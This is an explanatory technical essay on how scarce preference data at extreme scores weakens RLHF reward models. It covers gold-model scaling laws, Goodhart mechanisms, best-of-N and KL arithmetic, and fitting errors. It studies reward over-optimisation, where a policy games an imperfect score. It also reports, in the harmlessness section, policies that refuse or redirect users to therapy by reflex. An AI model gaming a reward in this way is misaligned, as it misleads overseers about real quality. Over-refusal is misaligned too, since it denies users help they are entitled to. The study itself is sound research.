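# Scarce training data at extreme scores: how it weakens learned reward models and what can be done

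## Reward models, proxy scores and their tails

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response's quality. Developers train reward models on judgements from people or other AI systems, then use the scores to steer a language model toward responses the judges would prefer. When the judges are human, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is used because most tasks have no fixed rule for scoring responses. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but there is no such rule for grading a letter of condolence. In their review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) count the lack of a reward signal among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on more tasks.

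The proxy score is the number that the reward model returns. The true reward is the quality that this number should track, as people, a correctness check or a stand-in judge would assess it. Most of the training data are ordinary responses, so the proxy score is best supported there. Optimisation pushes the language model toward responses with extreme proxy scores, where the reward model had few training examples. The harm from this scarcity depends a good deal on how developers train reward models and use the scores.

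### Learning a score from comparisons

Training starts from a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that produces responses is called a policy, and this one, before any optimisation against a reward model, is the base policy. The developers draw two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The two responses and the label make up a preference pair. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper about a software framework for this kind of training, describes the usual reward model as the fine-tuned model with its final layer replaced, so that the network outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next word.

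The labels are choices and the output is a number, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the probability of the labels in the data, which means minimising a loss equal to the average of −log P over the preferred responses. A network that has learned nothing gives every pair 50%, so its loss is log 2, about 0.693.

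The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a proxy score of 4 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Each label also gives direct evidence about only the two responses compared, so a comparison of two mediocre letters affects the score of an excellent one only through generalisation. Labels are also noisy, most of all when the two responses are close in quality. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula marked the worse response as the winner.

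### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model, called best-of-N, needs no further training. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explored it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. Developers who use it to gather data call it rejection sampling.

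Selecting the highest-scoring responses changes the distribution of responses, and KL divergence measures by how much. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy, and it is measured in nats. For best-of-N, the summarisation paper gives the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples. The formula is strictly an upper limit, because the bounds in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply a smaller divergence where the base policy gives single responses a sizeable probability.

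Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) for moving away from the supervised model. Its purpose was to limit over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward stops rising or falls. In outline, training then maximises

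average proxy score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

with the developers choosing λ. This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) usually set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.05. At that value, one extra point of proxy score multiplies a response's weight in the ideal policy by e²⁰, or roughly 485 million. Actual training need not get close to the ideal policy, but the figure gives some idea of how strongly the objective favours the highest scores. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the paper lowered the coefficient to 0.0325 and linked this to earlier findings that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

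### Two rankings, two tails

All the responses that the base policy might give to one prompt can be ranked by their proxy scores. The upper tail is a small fraction at the top of this ranking, for example the top 1%, and the lower tail is the same fraction at the bottom. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) locate each response by its quantile u in the ranking, so the top 1% begins at u = 0.99. In best-of-N sampling, the quantile of the selected response has density N·u^(N−1). The probability that this response is in the top 1% is 1% for N = 1, 47% for N = 64 and above 99% for N = 500. A reward model could therefore rank the lower 99% of responses very well and still select bad answers at N = 500. The average true reward of the selected responses then depends mainly on the right-hand end of the calibration curve Q(u), which gives the average true reward of responses at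 quantile u.

Ranking the same responses by true reward instead of by proxy score puts a different set on top. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the best-of-N winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy score came from a reward model with 12 million parameters, and the gold score came from a far larger reward model that stood in for human judges.

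| N | Winning response, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage on mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the expected answer, and the gold model rated it well, but its proxy score was unremarkable. The tornado ranked near the top on proxy score but was nearly as bad as the passage on clams. One riddle is weak evidence, and the pothole is a fairly good answer to this one. Gao and colleagues also warn that single questions do not follow the clean trend of the averages. Still, the example shows that a response can be extreme in one ranking and ordinary or poor in the other.

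Errors at the top of the proxy ranking also matter more than errors at the bottom. Selection discards low-scoring responses, so an error among them does harm only if it eliminates a good response. When a bad response receives a high score, the user gets that response.

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "tail". *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper about building better reward models, uses the word for the region of high true reward and argues that accuracy there determines how well training goes. Collecting excellent responses helps a reward model distinguish them from merely good ones, but it may not help with responses that get very high proxy scores without being excellent. Below, "upper tail" on its own always refers to the upper tail of the proxy score.

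### The gold-model experiment

Over-optimisation was known well before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it takes a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, and held back 10% of these comparisons for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

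The gold score rose, flattened and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the base policy, two short formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how much optimisation helps at first and β how strongly it hurts later. The best-of-N curve is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, so the form correctly predicted results it had not been fitted to. The formula for reinforcement learning is slightly weaker because its slope is infinite at the starting point, where they say it probably fails.

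The rise and fall does not depend on properties specific to neural networks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces it by exact calculation with five possible outputs. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. As N increases, best-of-N raises this to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10, because it increasingly selects one bad output with the top proxy score.

Larger proxy reward models did better in the OpenAI experiment, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

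The KL penalty, though commonly used, did no more than stopping the run early would have done. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. Gao and colleagues suspected that this finding was sensitive to their training settings, so it is probably safest not to rely on it heavily.

The experiments that varied the number of comparisons are the most relevant to scarce data. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. However, α and β did not change in a regular way with the amount of data, and the paper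 gives no law for the relationship.

Aouad and colleagues looked for that missing law with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The peak gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. If the square-root form held far beyond the data, achieving the same improvement again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Neither team varied where in the score range the comparisons fell, so both experiments measure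 only the effect of more data of the ordinary kind. They don't show whether the same number of labels would help more if more of them came from the upper tail.

A gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. In the 2022 study, the gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not carry over to human judges. The newer study at least mixes model families, with a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies. The setup also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want.

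The same shape also appears outside the laboratory setup. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as the recurring pattern of RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps rising after downstream evaluations have peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores.

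### Noise and extrapolation

This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Two of them, the ones that matter most here, require only selection on an imperfect measure.

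In regressional Goodhart the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high proxy selects partly for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose that true reward and noise are independent and normally distributed. A response whose proxy score lies s points above the average then has an expected true reward of

s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

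above the average. With equal variances, a response that scores four points above average is on average two points better, and luck accounts for the rest. That is disappointing but harmless in one respect, since the expected true reward still rises with the score. Noise of this kind cannot produce the falling half of the curve, as Gao and colleagues point out. Either the noise has a different distribution (with heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are less rare, selection can eventually lose everything it gained) or some other mechanism is at work.

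They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, where selection pushes into a region in which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In their example, perhaps longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, but this stops being true past some length that no labeller saw. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this mechanism into two cases. In the first, the model is insufficient, which can happen because there were too few observations to reveal the real relation or because someone preferred a simpler model. In the second, the model is right about everything observed, but the relation changes further out, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

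Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart and infer regressional Goodhart from the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α. They did not separately test this interpretation of the fitted curves. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Someone from the paper's team conceded that only part of regressional Goodhart separates this way and that "the rest is a bit blurry".

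Scarce tail data can strengthen both mechanisms. With few labels in the upper tail, the scores there depend more on which pairs the labellers happened to see, which adds to the noise that selection favours. In the formula above, a larger noise variance means that less of a high score is real. The reward model also has to extend a relation learned from ordinary responses into a region where hardly any label could contradict it. More data will not remove every error, since labellers disagree even about responses they have seen many times. But only labels from the upper tail can show that the relation changes there, which is the main argument for iterated online RLHF, in which labellers judge the optimised policy's own responses in repeated rounds.

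## Estimating how few training samples reach the tail

An ordinary preference dataset contains very few labels from the upper tail. Suppose a dataset has 44,000 preference pairs, and both responses in each pair are independent draws from the base policy. Each response has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% for its prompt, so the chance that both are is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Only about 4 of the 44,000 pairs would therefore compare two responses from the upper tail.

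About 870 more pairs contain exactly one such response. These pairs can show that a high-scoring response is worse than an ordinary one. But they give no direct evidence about which of two high-scoring responses is better, which is the comparison that matters once the policy produces almost only high-scoring responses.

The number of pairs is realistic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic, whose base dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The responses came from a model that had not yet been optimised against a reward model. The team later gathered more data by rejection sampling, usually with 16 draws. The best of 16 independent draws misses the top 1% only if all 16 miss it, so its chance of landing there is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Squaring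 this gives a 2.2% chance that both responses in a pair land there, which would be about 970 pairs out of 44,000.

| How each response is chosen | Chance of top 1% | Pairs with both in top 1% | Pairs with both in top 0.1% | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single draw | 1% | 4.4 | 0.04 | 88,000 |
| best of 16 | 14.9% | 971 | 11 | 1.4 million |
| best of 64 | 47.4% | 9,903 | 169 | 5.6 million |

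Without selection, labellers would have to judge 9.7 million pairs to produce 971 with both responses in the top 1%. *Chasing the Tail* describes this problem when it calls plain sampling from the base model extremely inefficient for finding excellent responses, although it refers to the tail of true reward.

The calculation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent once the prompt is fixed. If developers instead draw a single set of 16 responses and show the labeller the top two, the pair qualifies only if at least two of the 16 are in the top 1%. This happens 1.1% of the time, so the count falls from 971 pairs to about 480. The calculation also assumes that responses are ranked separately for each prompt. If all prompts are ranked together, two responses to the same easy prompt will tend to score high together, and more pairs will qualify.

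Dependence between different pairs matters less. A conversation in the Anthropic data typically contains about four comparisons, so 44,000 comparisons come from roughly 11,000 conversations. The expected count is still 4.4, but neighbouring comparisons share a topic and so are less varied. A more serious problem is that the 15% applies only to rankings by the reward model used for selection. A reward model trained later will rank the same responses somewhat differently, and fewer of them will be in its own top 1%.

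### How far optimisation outruns sampling

Choosing the best of 16 samples moves the policy at most 1.8 nats from the base policy. Reinforcement learning often moves it much further, and a simple conversion between KL divergence and rarity helps in judging how far.

Suppose that a new policy gives only responses from some set, which the base policy reaches with probability p, and that it keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. Every response in the set becomes 1/p times likelier than before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for all of them, so

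KL divergence = ln(1/p)

Restricting the policy to the top 1% therefore requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to restrict it to a set that the base policy reaches about once in 22,000 responses, and 20 nats is enough for a set that the base policy reaches about once in 485 million.

The 88,000 responses in the example would include about four from a set as rare as 1 in 22,000. The chance that they include any from the rarer set is about 1 in 5,500. In general, a dataset of n responses contains on average one response from a set that takes ln(n) nats of optimisation to reach, which is 11.4 nats here. Collecting ten times as many responses adds only 2.3 nats. Matching each extra nat of optimisation by plain sampling takes 2.7 times as much data.

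A policy needs a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy to confine itself to a set of responses that the reference policy produces with probability p. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies to responses grouped by reward. Part of the divergence comes from changing how often each group occurs, and the rest comes from rearranging responses within a group. Rearranging them doesn't change the reward, so an ideal optimiser changes only how often each group occurs. A policy at 10 nats therefore can't confine itself to a set rarer than 1 in 22,000, and it may get nowhere near that if its divergence comes from other changes.

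The conversion is only a rough guide, because even the ideal policy for the penalised objective reweights all responses smoothly instead of cutting off the base policy at a threshold. If the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed, reweighting by 10 nats raises the average score by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The base policy reaches that score about once in 260,000 responses, more than ten times less often than the conversion suggests.

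Because KL divergence is an average, a policy could also reach 10 nats by behaving exactly like the base policy half of the time and otherwise staying inside a set that has probability 1 in 1.9 billion under the base policy. Not all of the divergence raises the score, either. Divergence adds up over tokens, so 10 nats in a 300-token response is only 0.03 nats per token, and a slight drift in phrasing could account for all of it. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning needed so much more KL divergence than best-of-N in the gold-model experiment.

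Taken literally, the conversion soon gives absurd results. Bai and colleagues report divergences typically below 100 nats in their runs, but even 50 nats would correspond to one response in 5 × 10²¹. Divergences are also not always comparable across models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-constrained training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable while using only a small KL budget, and concludes that effective budgets depend on the model.

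Still, there is some evidence for the comparison with sampling. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed scores would give the same pattern, but their own explanation is more general. For a small change in the policy, the score should change in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with its square. They also saw similar scaling in the earlier summarisation work, which plotted the average reward of the top k of N samples against log(N/k), the same conversion as above with p = k/N. They suggest that reinforcement learning in this phase may change the policy much as rejection sampling would.

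Best-of-N is also close to the conversion. At N = 22,000, the conversion gives 10 nats, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves an upper bound of 9. The bound is one nat lower because the cut-off is softer, with the best of N draws landing in the top 1/N only about 63% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same conversion when it compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a KL limit, setting n to the exponential of the limit.

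### Rules that remove tail pairs

The count so far assumes that every pair ends up in the training set, but developers discard some. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and kept only comparisons where the preference was stronger than the weakest option. They included no ties. Two responses from the upper tail will often be hard to tell apart, so this rule probably removes a larger share of such pairs than of ordinary ones.

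*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate the size of the effect. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they could not call a tie. The team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. They discarded 10% of the tasks because even those three judgements were too far apart, and a further 22% of the samples because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

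The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When both responses got the same rating, the annotators had a consistent preference in only 45.5% of cases, and the rule removed the rest. If the rule kept the same share of the 4.4 tail pairs in the example, only about two would be left. This is a rough guess, because the equally rated pairs include pairs of equally bad responses.

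There are good reasons for such rules. In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect. When careful annotators split evenly on a pair, their labels give little evidence about which response is better. But an even split does suggest that the two are about equally good, and a dataset without ties also loses that information.

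Collection rules also limit which prompts have any tail. Anthropic's team chose tasks that were "as intuitive and familiar as possible" because they expected human judgement to be most useful there. Familiar tasks can still be hard. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the difficulty of the prompts in five open preference datasets, and it rated most of the prompts medium or hard.

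The mix of tasks was narrower than those grades might suggest. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each of the four general datasets, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. In the example with 44,000 pairs, a category with 4% of the pairs would have an expected 0.18 pairs with both responses in the top 1%. The reward model therefore has to infer what an excellent response looks like in that category almost entirely from other kinds of task.

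### When labellers choose the worse response

Anthropic's harmlessness data from 2022 is the clearest case of a collection rule leaving few samples in the tail. The base dataset had 42,000 comparisons from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that response. The team chose this design to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly.

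A reward model can learn from a pair of responses if the label marks the more harmful one, just as it can if the label marks the less harmful one. But each choice led the conversation toward more harmful content, so after the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. Even the less harmful response in a pair could be poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general point that when preference data lack responses with high true reward, the data may not determine the reward for such responses.

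Later data collection did little to fill the gap. Rejection sampling added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness, and the rounds with optimised policies added 22,000 for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues took one such policy, with 52 billion parameters, and compared its scores on held-out prompts with the scores of the comparison data, using the same reward model used to train the policy. The policy's scores were well within the range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts they were in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, nearly outside the distribution. The team concluded that the policy had over-optimised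 harmlessness while probably under-optimising helpfulness.

Their explanation is that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The policy only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be helpful. A better reply would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. The team called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator", and their data had almost no examples of this behaviour.

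More tail data might not have solved the problem, a possibility that Bai and colleagues raise. If a flat refusal is the least harmful response, its high score is correct and extra comparisons would only confirm it. The fault would then lie in the definition of harmlessness. Their partial remedy was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changes the balance between the two goals without adding any harmlessness data. They planned to have workers choose the best response in future, but in early attempts some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply, and they often made errors.

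In this case, the policy moved to the edge of the score distribution on the prompts where good examples were missing, and its behaviour became visibly worse. Without a comparison run on data from the opposite labelling rule, we cannot tell how much of this came from the missing examples.

### Recent public datasets

The shortage probably persists, but the public evidence is indirect. Recent datasets mostly record the gap between two responses or a user's reaction, and neither shows where a response ranks for its prompt.

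*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a distribution of response quality. Its dataset comes from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. In a sample of 10,000 cases, a language model classified what the user wrote after receiving a response. About 82% of these follow-ups expressed no view of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

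That 1% is not the top 1% of responses, because satisfied users rarely say thank you. Most of the neutral messages that Peng and colleagues checked by hand were new requests. The finished dataset is also more balanced than the raw sample, because they counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as approval and searched for neutral messages close to positive ones in the same conversation. This search added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%, which implies about 55,000 positives among the final 186,000 examples. But the highest label means only that the user was clearly satisfied. Adequate and brilliant responses can both get it, so the labels cannot rank responses within the tail.

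The published gaps between the scores of paired responses are even harder to interpret. Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in each pair with an independent reward model, and the three broadest datasets had a wide spread of gaps, extending to large positive values. Pairs of excellent responses have small gaps, so a dataset can have many large gaps and still have almost no pairs with both responses in the upper tail.

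*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports human preferences for 40,476 pairs of responses. The judgements cluster around a clear preference for one response on general, science and coding prompts, but around no preference on multilingual prompts. The team suspects that this difference is partly due to the two companies that supplied the annotators. The reward models are not trained on pairs whose average preference is zero, so if the team is right, the number of close pairs left for training depends on how a contractor trains its staff as well as on the responses.

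The responses in that dataset came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Some responses from the largest models may well have been in the upper tail for a small base policy of that period, but they could be ordinary for a stronger one. A fixed dataset can therefore lose tail coverage whenever developers move to a better base model.

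## How thin data makes the fitted scores wrong

In the 44,000-pair example, only about four pairs compare two responses from the upper tail. What a reward model learns about the best responses therefore depends heavily on chance in those few labels, and the resulting error can be large.

### One comparison and an unbounded score

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reduce the possible responses to three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so option 1 has a 73% chance of winning a comparison with either of the others. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 but only one between options 1 and 3.

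The thousand comparisons will split roughly 731 to 269. Labels on each side pull the scores in opposite directions, and the loss is lowest where the predicted win rate matches the observed share. The fitted gap between options 1 and 2 will therefore be close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07.

Option 3 appears in only one comparison, so no other label can offset the result. Suppose option 3 wins. The loss from that label is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is option 3's lead. The loss is 0.31 for a lead of one point, 0.0067 for five points and 0.00005 for ten. Because it keeps falling as the gap grows, no finite gap minimises it. Maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses scores to minimise this loss, therefore puts option 3 infinitely far ahead.

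Option 3 wins its only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, a policy optimised against the fitted scores chooses option 3, whose true reward is 0, over option 1. In the other 73% of cases the fitted gap is also infinite, but it has the correct sign, so choosing the top option does no harm.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily fix this. If each comparison keeps a fixed share of the data, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. But Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the rare comparison makes up only 1/n of n comparisons. There is then about a 37% chance that the dataset contains it exactly once, and 27% of those single labels are wrong, so the fit fails about 10% of the time. They prove a failure rate of at least 9% for every n above 500, and the excess loss on new data in those cases has no upper limit. A developer who collects more data but also optimises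 harder may be in a similar position, because harder optimisation leads to responses that are rarer in the data.

As the number of options grows, the chance of at least one such failure approaches 100%. Suppose 100 inferior options each face option 1 three times. Any one of them has a 1.9% chance of winning all three comparisons, but the chance that at least one does is 86%.

Training real reward models usually stops long before scores become infinite, and Bai and colleagues typically made only one pass over their data. Zhu and colleagues connect their example to an earlier observation from the InstructGPT work that the loss on test data can get worse after one pass. They blame the loss function, which they consider inadequate for "long-tailed" datasets, and propose a training method that gradually replaces hard labels with softer ones. A long-tailed dataset, in their sense, has many rarely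 compared options, whatever their scores. Responses in the upper tail of the proxy score are both rarely compared and likely to be selected.

### Selecting the luckiest score

As in regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score partly selects for scores that are too high by chance. The size of the error depends on how many comparisons each score is based on.

Suppose labellers compare an option n times with a reference response that is exactly as good, so the option has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. The option's fitted score relative to the reference is the log-odds, log(wins/losses), and its standard error is about 2/√n, which is 0.63 for n = 10 and 0.063 for n = 1,000.

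Suppose there are 100 such options, all equally good, and the policy picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With ten comparisons per option, the standard deviation is 0.63, so the highest score is too high by 2.51 × 0.63, or about 1.6. The reward model then predicts that this option will beat the reference 83% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. With 1,000 comparisons per option, the error is 0.16 and the predicted win rate is 54%.

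| Comparisons per option | Best of 10 options | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% | 56% |

All the options in the table have a true win rate of 50%. The top row is too optimistic because the normal approximation is poor for ten comparisons. Under the exact binomial distribution, the best record among 100 options is nine wins out of ten 57% of the time, eight wins 34% of the time and ten wins 9% of the time. Maximum likelihood would therefore most often predict a 90% win rate for the top-scoring option, and it would give an infinite score in the 9% of cases with ten wins. A common correction is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every record. Nine wins out of ten then become ten out of twelve, which lowers the prediction to 83%.

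The error falls quickly with more comparisons per option and rises slowly with the number of options. Keeping the error the same when going from 100 options to 10,000 takes only 2.4 times as many comparisons per option, though that is 240 times as many in total.

Uneven coverage makes the problem worse. Suppose 90 of the 100 options have 1,000 comparisons each and the other ten have only ten each. The scores of the 90 all stay within about 0.2 of zero. An option with ten comparisons needs only six wins to score 0.41, and it has a 38% chance of getting at least that many. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 99%, so the top-scoring option almost always comes from these ten, even though they are no better than the rest and only have noisier scores.

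This calculation assumes that all the options are equally good, which makes selection look as useless as possible. If their true rewards varied with a standard deviation of one point, the formula for regressional Goodhart implies that, on average, 71% of a high score's lead would reflect a higher true reward with ten comparisons per option, and over 99% would with 1,000.

In a language model's data, n stands for the number of pairs that bear on a given distinction, rather than the number of times labellers compared one particular response, since most responses appear in a single pair. For example, a reward model might have to learn whether a worked example improves an already excellent answer. Even if all 4.4 expected tail pairs in the 44,000-pair dataset contrasted answers with and without a worked example, the standard error would be about 0.95 points. An error of that size would make the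 model predict a 72% win rate for an even match. With the 971 tail pairs that best-of-16 sampling would provide, the standard error would be 0.064.

### Scoring responses unlike the data

Reward models can learn from pairs that occur only once because a single network scores all responses. Changing its weights to raise one score also changes many others, so a single label can't easily send one response's score to infinity. The network also scores responses unlike any that a labeller has judged, and those scores can be inaccurate. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this misgeneralisation and attribute it to the combination of very limited feedback and a network that only approximates the true reward.

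How inaccurate the fitted scores are depends on whether the learned pattern continues beyond the data. In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, a reward model scores answers by length alone. It has learned from 10,000 pairs of answers whose lengths typically differ by one standard deviation, and each extra standard deviation of length adds half a point, with a standard error of about 0.02. For an answer three standard deviations longer than any in the data, random error in this slope therefore adds only about 0.06 points of uncertainty to the answer's lead over the longest labelled answers.

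But suppose extra length stops helping at the edge of the data. The reward model still adds 1.5 points to an answer three standard deviations longer than the longest labelled answers, so it predicts an 82% win rate against them when the true rate is 50%. More pairs from inside the labelled range would shrink the sampling error of 0.06 but would not correct the 1.5-point error.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons written by people. In one comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the first response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The second response is fluent but gives the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. The team thinks this may be because researchers wrote that answer, whereas all the training responses came from language models.

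Extrapolation can also work well. Nearly all the comparison data in that project came from 52-billion-parameter models, so responses from much smaller models were quite different from the training data. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when the team optimised them against these reward models, although some of the runs with small policies became unstable.

### Hidden states that spread too far

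Something similar to the unbounded gap in the three-option example happens inside real networks. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that widely dispersed hidden-state norms are the main source of over-optimisation. They use that term to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar data. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to the rise and fall of true reward during policy training, though they study both.

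A hidden state is the vector of numbers that represents a prompt and response in the network just before it computes the score. The score is the product of the norm (length) of the final layer's weight vector, the norm of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In these experiments the weight vector's norm stayed close to one. Training could still lower the Bradley-Terry loss by widening the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and it did this partly by moving their hidden states further apart. The mean and variance of these distances increased during training, and a growing minority of pairs had very large distances.

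Hong and colleagues tested how well reward models score unfamiliar data. They trained the models on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, labelled by a gold model, and then measured how well each reward model's rankings agreed with the gold model's. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a reward model with 1 billion parameters, τ was 0.616 on new prompts with responses from the original 17 models, 0.512 on familiar prompts with responses from four new models, and 0.507 when both were new. Unfamiliar responses therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop. This may be partly because the four new models are all fairly small, so their responses could be closer in quality and harder to rank than those of the original 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca.

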